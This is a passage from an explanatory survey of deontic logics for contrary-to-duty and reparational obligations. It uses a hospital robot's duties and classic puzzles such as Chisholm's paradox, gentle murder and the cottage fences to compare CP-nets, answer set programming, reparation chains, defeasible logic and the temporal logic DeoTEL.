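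The middle comparison, which ranks a false alarm above an abandoned cart with a proper alert, goes beyond the hospital's rules. The duties O¬u, O(¬a | ¬u) and O(a | u) would all still hold if ranks 2 and 3 were swapped. The CP-net produces this order because its preference for staying applies whether or not the robot sends an alert. A hospital with frequent false alarms might prefer the opposite order.

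The paper proves that a duty, together with opposite follow-up duties for compliance and violation, always gives a consistent CP-net. It also distinguishes explicitly permitting either choice from having no rule about it, which standard deontic logic cannot do. In the paper's imaginary town, residents may keep cats or not, so worlds with and without a cat rank equally, but no rule mentions bobcats, so worlds with and without a bobcat are incomparable.

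However, the language only allows duties about a single simple statement, so "alert the ward or call a porter" cannot be a duty. Deciding which of two worlds is better is also hard in general, and takes time proportional to the number of propositions only if their dependencies form a tree. The robot's third rule violates this condition, because whether to report depends on both the cart and the alert, and the alert depends on the cart. This makes no practical difference with three propositions, but a large code of rules could contain many such loops.

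### Putting a cost on each violation

Answer set programming replaces the explicit ranking with a search. The programmer writes rules, and a solver returns answer sets, which are consistent sets of conclusions. In this notation "-p" means that p is definitely false, and "not p" means only that nothing establishes p. The encodings below use three kinds of line:

- `p :- q, not r.` adds p if q holds and nothing establishes r.
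- `:- p, q.` rejects any answer set that contains both p and q.
- `:~ p. [w:l]` is a weak constraint. It accepts p at a cost of w on level l, and the solver minimises the total cost, starting with the highest level.

Hatschka, Ciabattoni and Eiter (2023), in *Deontic Paradoxes in ASP with Weak Constraints*, start every program from the same core. For each action, the core guesses whether it is obligatory, whether it is forbidden and whether the agent does it. It rejects guesses in which an action is both obligatory and forbidden, or in which the agent disobeys. It also charges a small cost on level 1 for every obligation or prohibition, so that the solver does not invent any. A norm is then a larger cost for leaving an obligation out. For Ross's paradox, where a duty to mail a letter seemed to imply a duty to mail it or burn it, three lines are enough:

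```
:~ -O(mail). [1:2]
act(mail).
act(burn).
```

The solver returns two answer sets. Leaving out the prohibitions, of which there are none, they are:

```
{O(mail), Do(mail), -O(burn), -Do(burn)}
{O(mail), Do(mail), -O(burn), Do(burn)}
```

Mailing the letter is obligatory in both, but burning it is not obligatory in either. In the second, the agent both mails and burns the letter, which is ruled out once the programmer adds that nobody can do both.

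A contrary-to-duty obligation has its own pattern. For the robot, after declaring both actions, one would write:

```
:~ -O(stay). [1:2]
:~ -Do(stay), -O(alert). [1:2]
```

If the robot stays, the level 2 penalty is 0. If it leaves, the core no longer allows O(stay), so the first line adds a penalty of 1, and the solver avoids the second penalty by making the alert obligatory. If the robot leaves and doesn't raise the alert, the total is 2. The penalties rank these situations correctly, and the solver derives an actual duty to raise the alert. However, the duty to stay has drowned, meaning that the solver no longer derives it, and the only trace of the violation is the 1 in the total.

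Hatschka and colleagues tested their method on a version of the video game Pac-Man, using a program that filtered out forbidden moves before a trained agent chose one. When eating ghosts was banned, the agent ate an average of 0.013 blue and 0.018 orange ghosts per game over 1,000 games. With an earlier filter based on a different logic, the averages were 0.023 and 0.020. The new filter was also faster, taking 6.7 seconds compared with 10.1.

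One of their rule sets comes close to a reparational obligation. Pac-man must never eat the blue ghost, must not eat the orange one unless it has already eaten a ghost, and must stop for one move after eating any ghost. Under these rules, Pac-man ate 0.002 blue and 0.043 orange ghosts per game and won 89.9% of the time. The pause works as a response to the violation, but the first ghost eaten also lifts the ban on orange ghosts for the rest of the game, so this primary duty no longer applies once Pac-man has violated it.

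### Constraints that switch off

Gupta, Rajasekharan and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Deontic Modal Logic in ASP*, use no costs. They write a duty to do p as `:- not p.`, which rejects every answer set that does not establish p. Since people do break rules, they add a way to switch such a constraint off. Their program for Chisholm's story about Jones and the neighbours is:

```
-go :- not go, not -go.
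:- go, not tell.
:- -go, not -tell.
-go.
```

The first line rejects any answer set in which Jones does not go, unless another line establishes that he does not. The last line does establish this, so the first has no effect. The third then requires that he does not tell the neighbours he is coming. If we let the solver choose freely whether he tells them, the only answer set is:

```
{-go, -tell}
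```

The contradiction is gone, and the program is shorter and easier to read than one built on the common core. The three computational approaches compare as follows:

| Approach | Puzzles worked through | What the user must supply |
|---|---|---|
| *Modeling Contrary-to-Duty with CP-nets* | dogs and fences | the propositions that each preference depends on |
| Hatschka and colleagues | Ross's letter, a clash between dinner with a friend and a child's emergency, fences at seaside cottages | the type and importance of each norm, the actions that exclude each other, and every rule that an exception affects |
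| Gupta and colleagues | Chisholm, dogs and warning signs, asparagus, gentle murder, Ross's letter, and several others | the circumstances that switch off each norm |

The list for Gupta and colleagues is the longest, but their encoding also gives up the most. If we delete the last line of the Chisholm program and let the solver choose freely whether Jones goes, it accepts both a world where he goes and tells the neighbours and a world where he does neither, and the encoding does not rank the first above the second. For the hospital robot, leaving and raising the alert would be as acceptable as staying, which the ranking was meant to prevent.

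Unless the programmer also writes a switch for the follow-up duties, the program has no answer set when Jones stays at home and tells the neighbours that he is coming. Gupta and colleagues' version of gentle murder has the same gap. They note that Smith cannot kill in it without killing gently, and they count this as a solution. But the program then cannot represent a brutal murder, just as a traffic rule written as a necessity cannot represent a car that runs the stop sign.

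## Chains of reparation, and telling violations from exceptions

With a ranking of worlds, somebody has to build the ranking as well as write the rules. Governatori and Rotolo put the order into the norm itself. Their connective ⊗ joins a duty to its fallbacks, best first, so the hospital robot's three rules become one norm:

stay ⊗ alert ⊗ report

Only the first duty applies at the start. Each later duty applies if the robot violates the one before it, and fulfilling the later duty makes up for that violation.

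### Merging separate norms

Legislators seldom write chains. They write separate norms, often in different parts of a code, so Governatori and Rotolo give a rule for joining them. They write Γ ⊢ A for "in circumstances Γ, A is obligatory". In its simplest form, the rule is:

- From Γ ⊢ A and Δ, ¬A ⊢ B, infer Γ, Δ ⊢ A ⊗ B.

The second norm applies when the duty in the first one fails, so the rule treats B as the reparation of A. A similar rule extends an existing chain. For the robot, the two give:

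1. ⊢ stay
2. ¬stay ⊢ alert
3. ¬stay, ¬alert ⊢ report
4. ⊢ stay ⊗ alert (from 1 and 2)
5. ⊢ stay ⊗ alert ⊗ report (from 3 and 4)

Line 5 covers everything in the other four lines, so the logic discards them. It must first make every possible merger, because a norm that looks redundant may still be needed to build another chain.

Discarding the old norms changes the verdict on the robot. If it leaves the cart and raises the alert, it has broken line 1, which mentions no repair. Under line 5, it has broken the norm and repaired the breach. Governatori and Rotolo call a situation ideal if the first duty in the chain is met, sub-ideal if a later one is met instead, and non-ideal if none is:

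| What the robot does | Link it fulfils | Status |
|---|---|---|
| stays with the cart | first | ideal |
| leaves and raises the alert | second | sub-ideal |
| leaves, raises no alert, files the report | third | sub-ideal |
| leaves and does neither | none | non-ideal |

The alert and the report get the same label, although the hospital prefers the alert. Governatori and Rotolo leave finer grading to future work, but the chain already contains the information needed for it, since we can count how many steps down the robot had to go.

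Each link in a chain has to be a simple statement. In Governatori and Rotolo's example, John eats a cake that his mother was saving for guests, and she tells him to buy another or apologise. Their language has no "or", so the closest encoding is a pair of chains that list the two repairs in opposite orders. If two norms prescribe opposite repairs for the same breach, a further rule removes both and leaves the original duty without a repair.

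### Finding the duty that applies now

Governatori, Olivieri and colleagues (2016), in *Sequence Semantics for Norms and Obligations*, treat chains as generators of ordinary obligations. For a chain with three links, their axioms give:

- (a ⊗ b ⊗ c) → O a
- (a ⊗ b ⊗ c) ∧ ¬a → O b
- (a ⊗ b ⊗ c) ∧ ¬a ∧ ¬b → O c

The first axiom holds whatever the robot does, so the robot still ought to be with the cart after leaving it. Once it has left, it also ought to alert staff.

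An alternative version of the axioms replaces ¬a with O a ∧ ¬a, which requires a violation and not just the fact that a is false. The two versions differ when another norm blocks the primary duty. If a nurse takes charge of the cart and sends the robot away, and her order has priority, the robot has no duty to stay. The first version still requires the robot to raise the alert because it has left, while the second does not, since the robot has violated nothing. Reparational obligations need the second version, for the same reason that a duty to destroy data should not apply to data that a court ordered someone to collect.

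In the semantics of Governatori and colleagues, something is obligatory only if a norm generates the obligation, so a legal outcome can include a forbidden act. They also explain why they do not define these obligations through a set of acceptable worlds. If leaving and raising the alert is still legal, the robot must do both in some acceptable world, and in standard deontic logic it would then be permitted to leave.

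How much does ⊗ add to ordinary conditionals? Lang (2020), in *A Reduction in Violation Logic*, proves that as a premise, the chain a ⊗ b ⊗ c yields exactly the same obligations as this formula:

O a ∧ (¬a → O b) ∧ (¬a ∧ ¬b → O c)

The underlying logic is weaker than standard deontic logic. It has neither axiom K nor inheritance, so a duty to murder gently does not imply a duty to murder. In this logic, a robot that only has to determine its current duties does not need ⊗. The chain adds the information that b makes up for violating a, and c for violating b. Without it, one could not tell a repaired violation from an unrepaired one.

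### Rules that can lose

The nurse's order is an exception, and chains by themselves have no means of expressing it. Governatori and Rotolo therefore combined ⊗ with defeasible logic, in which one rule can defeat another, and used the combination to represent business contracts. Neufeld (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance*, summarises the deontic version, which she uses to supervise learning agents. It has five ingredients:

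- Facts describe the situation.
- Strict rules (→) have no exceptions.
- Defeasible rules (⇒) support a conclusion unless something defeats them.
- Defeaters (⇝) can block a conclusion but cannot establish one.
- A superiority relation determines which of two conflicting rules wins.

Neufeld uses a traffic regulation to show why several kinds of rule are needed. The regulation forbids drivers to proceed at a red light but permits them to turn right if it is safe. The permission works as a defeater. A human driver knows that turning right is a way of proceeding, but a machine needs a strict rule to make that connection, and perhaps another to classify passing within a metre of an object as unsafe.

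The robot's norms take two lines. In both, the arrow leads to an obligation or blocks one:

- r1: ⇒ stay ⊗ alert ⊗ report
- r2: nurse has taken over ⇝ ¬stay

A conclusion that follows from facts and strict rules alone is settled. For any other conclusion, such as "the robot ought to stay", the prover proceeds as follows:

1. It looks for a rule that supports the conclusion and whose conditions are all met. Here r1 qualifies, since it has no conditions.
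2. It checks that the facts and strict rules do not establish the opposite.
3. It goes through every rule and defeater on the other side. Each one must either have a condition that fails or lose to a stronger rule that supports the conclusion.

If no nurse has taken over, r2 does not apply and the robot ought to stay. If it has left anyway, it has violated that duty, and the prover tests the second link, "the robot ought to alert staff", in the same way. If a nurse has taken over, r2 applies and no stronger rule defeats it. The prover then can't establish the duty to stay, so there is no violation and the later links remain inactive.

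These proofs are quick to find. Neufeld notes that the time to compute all the conclusions grows only linearly with the size of the rule set, and a prover called SPINdle computes them automatically.

### White fences, with and without a cliff

The author of the rules still has to know which ones are exceptions. Henry Prakken and Marek Sergot devised the holiday-cottage regulations to show how easily this goes wrong. Prakken and Sergot, in *Dyadic Deontic Logic and Contrary-to-Duty Obligations*, use three rules:

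1. No cottage may have a fence.
2. Any fence that does exist has to be white.
3. Owners of seaside cottages may put up a fence.

Someone with a fence by the sea has done nothing wrong, because rule 1 does not apply there. Someone inland with a white fence complies with rule 2 but violates rule 1, and has to pay any fine for that violation.

A popular way to handle exceptions is to let the more specific rule win. This works for rule 3, which covers only cottages by the sea and so overrides the general ban on fences. But rule 2 is also more specific than rule 1, since it covers only cottages with fences, and it conflicts with rule 1 because a white fence is a fence. The principle therefore cancels the ban for everyone who has put up a white fence, and the inland owner escapes the fine by having built one.

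In *An Update Semantics for Defeasible Obligations*, van der Torre and Tan (1999) want to give offenders as little opportunity as possible to pass off a violation as an exception. They replace the sea with a cliff, and the permission with a duty to have a white fence there. Their earlier paper, *Cancelling and overshadowing* (1995), distinguishes a duty that another duty cancels, as the cliff rule cancels the ban on fences, from a duty that a violation overshadows. An overshadowed duty is still in force but is no longer the most useful guide to what to do next.

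To represent the difference, they rank worlds separately by how ideal and how normal they are, an approach that Tan and van der Torre (1995) in *DefDiode* had already proposed and that resembles Parent's solution to the asparagus problem. All worlds start out level, and each rule then changes the rankings:

1. "No fence" puts worlds without a fence above worlds with one.
2. "If there is a fence, a white fence" compares worlds with fences only to each other, and puts the white ones on top. This is compatible with step 1.
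3. "If there is a cliff, a white fence" compares a white fence near a cliff with everything else the owner could do there, including having no fence. This contradicts step 1, so the logic marks worlds with a cliff as less normal. Among those worlds, it withdraws the preference for no fence over a white one, and puts the white fence on top.

To decide whether an owner has violated a duty, the logic looks for a better world that is at least as normal and that the owner has ruled out. Facts outside the owner's control, such as the cliff, must be the same in both worlds. The results are:

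| Cottage | Best alternative with the same surroundings | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| no cliff, white fence | no fence | violation |
| no cliff, brown fence | no fence | violation |
| cliff, white fence | nothing better | no violation |
| cliff, brown fence | white fence | violation |
| cliff, no fence | white fence | violation |

This gives the right verdicts but takes a lot of computation. The result can depend on the order in which the logic processes the rules, so van der Torre and Tan define a valid conclusion as one that follows in every order that leaves all the rules accepted, and ten rules have 3,628,800 possible orders.

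A chain with a defeater also separates the two cases:

- ⇒ ¬fence ⊗ white
- cliff ⇝ fence

Without a cliff, nothing defeats the ban on fences, since the duty to have a white fence is a later link in the same chain and can't defeat the first. With a cliff, the defeater blocks the ban, so a fence is not a violation. The second link is then never active, and the fence may be any colour. If the regulations are meant to require white fences everywhere, the colour rule has to be a separate conditional that applies whenever there is a fence, whether or not the fence is a violation. The English sentence "if there is a fence, it must be white" allows both readings.

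### When the repair is itself violated

Chains allow one breach to follow another, which raises the question of what the last repair makes up for. Governatori (2014), in *ICT Support for Regulatory Compliance of Business Processes*, answers it with a definition meant for checking company procedures. For each obligation o, Comp(o) is the set of obligations that compensate for violating it. On a given trace, o is compensated if somebody has violated it and, for every obligation in Comp(o), one of these is true:

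1. It is not violated.
2. It is violated, but is itself compensated.

The second clause makes the definition recursive. Governatori also mentions a stricter version without this clause, for legal systems in which compensating for a failed compensation does not make up for the original violation.

Take the shift in which the robot leaves the cart, raises no alert and files the report. Comp(stay) contains only the alert, and Comp(alert) contains only the report:

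- The robot has filed the report, so the missing alert is compensated under both versions.
- The robot has violated the duty to alert staff, so leaving the cart fails clause 1. It passes clause 2, because the missing alert is compensated.

Under the recursive version, the robot has compensated for both violations, so the shift counts as weakly compliant. Under the stricter version, leaving the cart remains uncompensated, so the shift is not compliant.

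The definition also needs a condition that Comp(o) is not empty. If the robot files no report either, Comp(report) is empty, because nothing compensates for a missing report, and a requirement on "every obligation in Comp(report)" is trivially satisfied. Taken literally, the definition then counts the missing report as compensated, and with it the missing alert and the unattended cart, so the worst shift would be weakly compliant. Governatori includes the non-empty condition in his separate definition of a compensable obligation.

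Which version is better depends on what the repair achieves. The recursive one suits debts, where a late payment with a surcharge can settle the whole account. It suits the medicine cart less well, because the alert brings someone to the cart while the tablets are still on it, and a report at the end of the shift does not. But under the stricter version, a robot that only checks whether its conduct is compliant has no reason to file a report once it has failed to raise the alert, since the shift is non-compliant either way. The recursive version gives it a reason, but ranks the alert and the report equally. To distinguish all four of the hospital's grades, the robot has to keep track of its position in the chain as well.

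### Keeping a promise and apologising, again

Chains also bear on the pragmatic oddity, the supposed duty to both keep a promise and apologise for not keeping it. If the two duties are written as keep ⊗ apologise, both O keep and O apologise follow when the promise is broken. The oddity arises only if the logic combines these into a single obligation. The basic logic of Governatori and colleagues has no rule for combining obligations, but adding one brings the oddity back.

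Leaving out the rule for combining duties goes too far. If the robot ought to stay with the cart and ought to keep it locked, a planner should be able to conclude that it ought to do both. The rule-based approach combines two duties only if neither depends on a violation of the other. A rule-based prover can check this because it builds each conclusion step by step from facts and rules. Its derivation of "you ought to apologise" uses the violation of the duty to keep the promise, so it does not combine those two duties. It can combine the duties to stay with the cart and to keep it locked because their derivations are independent.

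Checking a single combination takes little computation. One way is to take each duty in turn, disable every link that a violation of the others would activate, and see whether the duty still follows. For a combination of five duties, this takes five extra runs of a fast prover, plus some care where a disabled link had been blocking another rule. Listing every acceptable combination takes far more computation, since 20 duties can form 1,048,555 combinations of two or more. A planner should therefore check only the combinations it needs.

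Fast computation also depends on keeping the statements simple. Lang shows that if the links of a chain can be arbitrary formulas, working out which obligations follow is coNP-complete, or as hard as checking validity in classical propositional logic. No known method solves either problem quickly in every case.

### Does every fallback make amends?

The merging rule turns any duty that applies when A fails into a reparation of A. For an alert or a fine this may be right, but the rule gives strange results for the classic puzzles, which Governatori and Rotolo use as tests:

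- For Jones and his neighbours, the merged norm is go ⊗ ¬tell. If Jones stays at home and keeps quiet, his silence repairs his failure to help.
- For gentle murder, the merged norm is ¬murder ⊗ gentle, so a gentle murder is a repaired violation.

The same would happen to the inland cottage. Merging the first two regulations gives ¬fence ⊗ white, so painting the fence white repairs the violation, although Prakken and Sergot hold that the fine is still due.

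Gentle murder causes a further problem because the language has no "if" or "and" inside its norms, so it can't express that whoever murders gently also murders. Governatori and Rotolo suggest that one could write the second duty as a duty to murder, which gives ¬murder ⊗ murder. This removes the contradiction, but it also removes the ban on murder, because in their logic the chain is satisfied whether or not Smith murders Jones.

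Governatori and Rotolo defend the general approach from the point of view of the person subject to the norm. A law with a sanction lets that person either comply or accept the sanction, which is acceptable but less ideal. They call accepting the sanction a special kind of exception, though one that leaves the primary duty in force. This reasonably describes a parking fine, but it does not fit a rule about how to commit a murder, which limits the harm without offering Smith an acceptable alternative.

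Governatori's later work is more cautious. *Thou Shalt is not You Will* separates compensatory obligations from other contrary-to-duty obligations and also rewrites ⊗ as a temporal operator. The 2016 axioms for ⊗ omit the merging rule, although Lang points out that three of the same researchers use it again in a 2018 paper. Without that rule, a chain exists only where somebody has written one. Jones's silence, Smith's gentleness and the white fence can then remain ordinary conditional duties, and Lang's result implies that an agent can still derive every duty it would have derived from a chain.

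The objection therefore counts against automatic merging more than against ⊗ itself. But without merging, a program can no longer tell from the form of the rules which duties are repairs. Someone has to read the text and decide, and the answer is not always obvious. Governatori's paper on business processes gives two examples of compensation. In one, contributors to a software project promise to cover the foundation's losses if they breach their warranties, which plainly makes amends. In the other, an Australian telecommunications code requires suppliers to resolve complaints fairly and to escalate them internally if the customer asks. Governatori counts the escalation as a less ideal alternative to a fair resolution. If a company encodes it as compensation, its compliance checker will accept an unfairly handled complaint as long as somebody escalated it.

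## Deadlines, lasting duties and repeated violations

A chain such as stay ⊗ alert ⊗ report puts the hospital robot's duties in order, but it has no place for "at once" or "before the shift ends". Timing also decides how often the robot can break a rule and what remains of the duty afterwards. The robot's rules belong to three temporal types:

- The duty to alert staff is a punctual obligation. The robot must fulfil it as soon as it arises.
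- The duty to stay with the cart is a maintenance obligation. It applies at every moment until a deadline, here the end of the shift.
- The duty to file a report is an achievement obligation. The robot must fulfil it at least once before a deadline.

| Type | When the agent violates it | What remains after a violation | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|
| punctual | in the state where it falls due | nothing, unless the trigger occurs again | the passing of that state |
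| maintenance | in every state up to the deadline where the required condition fails | the same duty, which the agent can violate again | the deadline |
| achievement | once, at the deadline | depends on the norm | fulfilment or, in many norms, the deadline |

Only some duties persist after their deadlines pass. A taxpayer who misses the filing date still has to file, but a baker who misses the wedding no longer has to deliver the cake. *Characterising Deadlines in Temporal Modal Defeasible Logic* (2007) therefore treats persistence after the deadline as a separate feature of a norm, alongside its type and the presence of a sanction. *Modeling and Managing Temporal Obligations in GUCON Using SPARQL-star and RDF-star* (Akaichi, Flouris and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of an imaginary hospital where a doctor must sign a patient's diagnostic report within 12 hours of discharge. The patient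 presumably still needs the report after that deadline.

For maintenance obligations, the number of violations depends on the length of a time step. A robot that leaves its cart for one minute commits sixty violations if the trace has a state for every second, and one if it has a state for every minute. The difference matters when each violation carries a penalty, but not when we only want to know whether the robot complied.

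### Whether time alone removes the contradictions

Since at least the early 1980s, when Richmond Thomason argued for basing deontic logic on tense logic, some logicians have hoped that adding time would remove the contradictions that follow a violation. They reason that the secondary duty comes later than the primary one, so the two may never apply at the same moment.

This works well for the promise to meet a friend on Friday. Until Friday evening, you ought to keep it. Afterwards you can't, so a logic that drops expired duties leaves only the duty to apologise on Saturday. The two duties no longer hold at the same time.

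The solution works only if the primary duty has ended by the time the secondary one begins. A maintenance obligation still applies after it is violated, so the two overlap. Just after the robot leaves its cart, for example, it still has a duty to stay. In standard deontic logic, that duty and the rule against false alarms together forbid an alert, while the alert rule requires one. The duties to stay and to alert belong to the same state, so giving each state its own set of duties doesn't resolve the conflict.

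Separating duties by time also doesn't help when the violation and the secondary duty coincide. A forbidden fence at an inland cottage ought to be white for as long as it stands, and the duty to murder gently applies during the murder itself. Likewise, in a neighbourhood where dogs are forbidden, a household that has one must display a warning sign for as long as the dog is there.

In Chisholm's example the order is reversed, because Jones should tell his neighbours before he goes to help them. Claßen and Delgrande initially treated such conditionals as rules about the action that immediately follows the current one. They later added a simple notion of intention, so that a rule can also refer to an action the agent has committed to perform in the foreseeable future. Jones's duty to tell his neighbours can then depend on whether he has committed to going. This is sensible in Jones's case,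 but it would be worrying as a general principle, since people could change their duties by changing their plans.

A logic for reparational obligations therefore needs time, but it also needs a way to cope with conflicting duties in the same state.

### Facts and duties in DeoTEL

Soldà, Cabalar and colleagues (2025), in *Tackling Temporal Deontic Challenges with Equilibrium Logic*, combine the two in a logic called DeoTEL. It extends answer set programming to traces. In LTL, a state lists the facts at one moment. In DeoTEL, it can also list duties. For any simple statement p, a state may contain these literals:

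- p or -p: p is true, or p is definitely false
- O p or -O p: p is obligatory, or definitely not obligatory
- F p or -F p: p is forbidden, or explicitly permitted

In this section, F means "forbidden", not "eventually", and F p is equivalent to O(-p). The operators "not" and "-" differ as they do in other answer set programs. For example, "not F park" means there is no evidence of a ban on parking, while "-F park" means somebody has permitted it.

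An obligation to do p is violated in a state that contains both O p and -p. Missing evidence of p is not enough. This is a cautious choice for duties such as deleting personal data, where Akaichi and colleagues note that compliance is hard to confirm in real time. To make missing evidence count as a violation, a programmer must add a rule that makes p false by default.

Standard deontic logic rules out any state where p is both obligatory and forbidden. DeoTEL weakens this axiom, D, and rules out such a state only if it contains neither p nor -p. Once the state settles whether p happened, one of the two duties has been violated, and the logic accepts the conflict:

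| The state contains | Standard deontic logic | DeoTEL |
|---|---|---|
| O p, F p | rejects | rejects |
| O p, F p, p | rejects | accepts, with a violated prohibition |
| O p, F p, -p | rejects | accepts, with a violated obligation |

The weakened axiom tests only whether the facts are settled, not what caused the conflict. It therefore accepts both a conflict caused by the agent's own earlier violation and a conflict between two badly drafted laws, once the agent has acted on it. If a program settles every fact in every state, the axiom never rejects anything.

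DeoTEL also makes O(p or q) equivalent to "O p or O q", which is unusual. A duty to mail a letter therefore no longer produces a new duty to mail it or burn it, but the logic cannot express a duty to choose between two acts. If a robot must alert the ward or call a porter, at least one of these acts is individually obligatory in each answer set. In an answer set where the alert is obligatory, a robot that calls a porter instead violates its duty.

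### Carrying a duty forward

There are two obvious ways to write a lasting duty, and both cause problems. The first is to put a temporal formula inside the obligation operator O, as in "it is obligatory to pay by January". Paying by January implies paying by February, by March and so on. Soldà and colleagues point out that each of these then becomes a duty too, so nobody can count how many duties a person has fulfilled or violated.

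The other is to use "until". *A discrete-time temporal deontic STIT logic based on interpreted systems* (Rong and Ding, 2025) gives the example of a borrower who must pay interest every year until they repay the principal. Its "until", like LTL's, requires the awaited event to happen, so the formula would be false of a borrower who never repays, even though that borrower owes interest the longest.

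DeoTEL instead uses a repeater, an extra statement that works like a switch. Each repeater has some content to repeat and a list of stopping conditions. Two rules govern it:

1. Whenever the repeater is on, its content holds.
2. If the repeater is on, no stopping condition holds now, and nothing cancels it in the next state, then it is also on in the next state.

Soldà and colleagues define the two lasting types of obligation as repeaters. Here d is the deadline:

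- Maintenance, M(p, d): repeat "O p", and stop at d.
- Achievement, A(p, d): repeat "if d or p, then O p", and stop at d or p.

A maintenance obligation continues after a violation, because a violation is not a stopping condition. Soldà and colleagues contrast this with an earlier temporal answer set approach by Laura Giordano, Alberto Martelli and Daniele Theseider Dupré, in which the duty ended at its first violation. Under that approach, a robot that had left its cart once could stay away for the rest of the shift without another violation.

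The conditional in the achievement repeater makes O p appear only once, either when the agent does p or at the deadline if it hasn't. Each achievement obligation therefore produces exactly one fulfilment or one violation. However, an agent that looks only at the O literals in the current state won't know about the duty until O p appears. To know earlier, it has to plan ahead or check which repeaters are on.

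Both repeaters are still on in the deadline state, since a stopping condition only prevents them from reaching the next state. So the robot can file its report in the state where the shift ends. If the hospital wants the report earlier, someone has to set an earlier deadline.

The hospital's rules then take three lines, each of which applies in every state:

- shift starts → M(stay, shift ends)
- O stay ∧ -stay → O alert
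- O alert ∧ -alert → A(report, shift ends)

This encoding can require several alerts for a single absence. Suppose the robot stays away for five states. In each one, it violates the duty to stay and therefore has a duty to raise the alert. If it alerts staff only once, it violates the other four alert duties and must file a report. To avoid this, the second line should apply only when an absence begins, that is, when the robot was with the cart in one state and is wrongly away in the next. DeoTEL can express that condition, but the English rule "if it leaves the cart unattended, it must alert staff" doesn't show that it is needed.

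### The quarantine rules, state by state

Soldà and colleagues demonstrate the logic with rules for a pandemic:

- A: A positive test obliges you to stay in quarantine until a negative one.
- B: If you are already in quarantine at the time of the positive test, you must also report this before the negative one.
- C: While you are violating the duty to quarantine, you must not report that you are in quarantine.
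- D: If you violate the duty to quarantine, you must pay a fine by the end of the month.

With q for "in quarantine", r for "reports the quarantine" and f for "pays the fine", the rules become:

- A: positive → M(q, negative)
- B: positive ∧ q → A(r, negative)
- C: O q ∧ -q → F r
- D: O q ∧ -q → A(f, month ends)

Suppose someone tests positive at home, goes out the next day without having reported anything, and is still out when a negative result arrives. The rules give the following trace:

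| State | Facts | Duties in the state | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | positive, q | O q | The person complies. The repeater for the report comes on. |
| 1 | -q | O q, F r | First violation of the quarantine. The repeater for the fine comes on. |
| 2 | negative, -q | O q, O r, F r | Second violation of the quarantine. The report is both obligatory and forbidden. |
| 3 | month ends | O f | The person pays now or violates the duty to pay. |

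The dilemma arises in state 2. The negative test is the deadline for the report, so the report finally becomes obligatory. But rule C forbids the report, because the quarantine duty still applies in the deadline state and the person is still violating it. If the state specifies whether the person reports, the logic accepts the state, and the person violates either the ban by reporting or the duty to report by staying silent. If the state doesn't specify this, there is no answer set.

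This is adequate for an auditor who already knows what the person did. To plan ahead, a programmer would have to add that the person either reports or definitely doesn't, and the solver would then return both options without ranking them. The person could have done better earlier by reporting in state 0, or by going home before the negative test and reporting then. A false report in state 1 would also have ended the duty to report, because DeoTEL would count it as fulfilling rule B while violating rule C.

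Under Rule D, a single payment in state 3 covers both of the person's quarantine violations, because both switch on the same repeater. This means that two people who each stay out for ten days within one month can owe different amounts. Someone who pays only on the last day owes one fine, while someone who pays every day owes ten, because each new violation switches the repeater on again. Avoiding this difference requires a way to match repairs to particular violations.

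Soldà and colleagues call the fine compensatory, but the formula for rule D doesn't make it so. Paying fulfils the duty to pay, but the trace still contains two quarantine violations, with no record that they have been compensated. A chain written with ⊗ includes that information. In DeoTEL, a programmer would have to add a marker for compensated violations.

A further rule cancels the quarantine and reporting duties when the lockdown ends, by making both repeaters definitely false. It doesn't cover the fine, so people who have already violated the quarantine still have to pay. But if somebody tests positive in a state where the lockdown is ending, rule A makes the quarantine repeater true while the cancellation rule makes it false, so the program has no answer set. Rule A should therefore apply only if the lockdown isn't over.

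An exception suspends a duty without cancelling it. In a variant of rule A, the repeater's content is "O q, unless leaving is explicitly permitted". An emergency switches on another repeater, which permits leaving until the emergency is over. O q is then absent, so going out isn't a violation and triggers neither the ban on reporting nor the fine. The quarantine repeater stays on throughout, so the duty returns after the emergency if the person still hasn't tested negative.

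### Gentle murder in DeoTEL

Gentle murder tests the weakened axiom without any help from time, since the killing and its gentleness belong to the same state. Soldà and colleagues use three rules that apply in every state: killing is forbidden, anyone who kills must kill gently, and a duty to kill gently implies a duty to kill. They add the fact that the agent kills in state 1. The answer set is:

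- state 0: F kill
- state 1: kill, F kill, O kill, O gentle
- every later state: F kill

There is no contradiction, because state 1 determines that the agent kills. The ban also remains in force, so a second murder would be a second violation.

But O kill remains. The agent kills in state 1, so by the logic's definition the agent has fulfilled an obligation to kill while violating the prohibition. A program that rewarded fulfilled obligations would therefore reward the killing. DeoTEL keeps the paradoxical conclusion but prevents it from producing other conclusions or carrying over to later states.

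The solver deolingo, which handles the version of this logic without time, gives the same result for the holiday cottages. In *deolingo*, Cabalar and Moar encode the regulations with a rule that a duty to have a white fence implies a duty to have a fence. In their worked example, a cottage by the sea, the solver reports that a fence is permitted and lists no obligations. If we move the cottage inland, the rules make the fence both forbidden and obligatory. The weakened axiom allows this because the fence exists.

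DeoTEL also keeps the pragmatic oddity, at least formally. O(p and q) is equivalent to "O p and O q", so if a robot ought to return to its cart and ought to alert staff that it has left, it ought to do both together. In DeoTEL the combined duty is only shorthand for the two separate ones, and there is no ideal world in which both happen. A planner that checks duties one at a time would handle this correctly, but one that treats the combination as a goal might not.

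### What it takes to run the logic

Deciding whether a set of DeoTEL rules has any answer set is EXPSPACE-complete, which means that the memory required can grow exponentially with the size of the rules. The complexity is this high because DeoTEL can express very hard problems, such as finding a plan that is certain to work when the agent doesn't know its starting state.

Soldà and colleagues therefore identify a smaller fragment, with three restrictions:

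- After the initial state, each rule draws conclusions about the next state from the present and next states, so the future never determines the past.
- No rule has an "or" in its conclusion.
- No group of statements supports itself in a circle.

For such a program, checking whether some property always holds is PSPACE-complete, and the translation into LTL is only polynomially longer. Checking therefore needs only polynomial memory, though it can still take exponential time. LTL satisfiability and classical planning are just as hard in the worst case, and engineers solve useful instances of both. All the examples in the paper, including the quarantine rules, fit into this fragment, so the high general complexity is a poor guide to how hard rules of this kind are to check. Šimkus, in *A Definitional Fragment of Temporal Equilibrium Logic*, finds another PSPACE-complete fragment of the underlying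 temporal logic, whose rules allow more complex temporal conditions.

As of 2025, Soldà and colleagues had proved that DeoTEL could be translated for existing solvers, but had not built an implementation. They planned to use telingo, an answer set solver with temporal operators over finite traces (Cabalar, Kaminski and colleagues, *telingo = ASP + Time*). They also planned to extend the logic to several agents.

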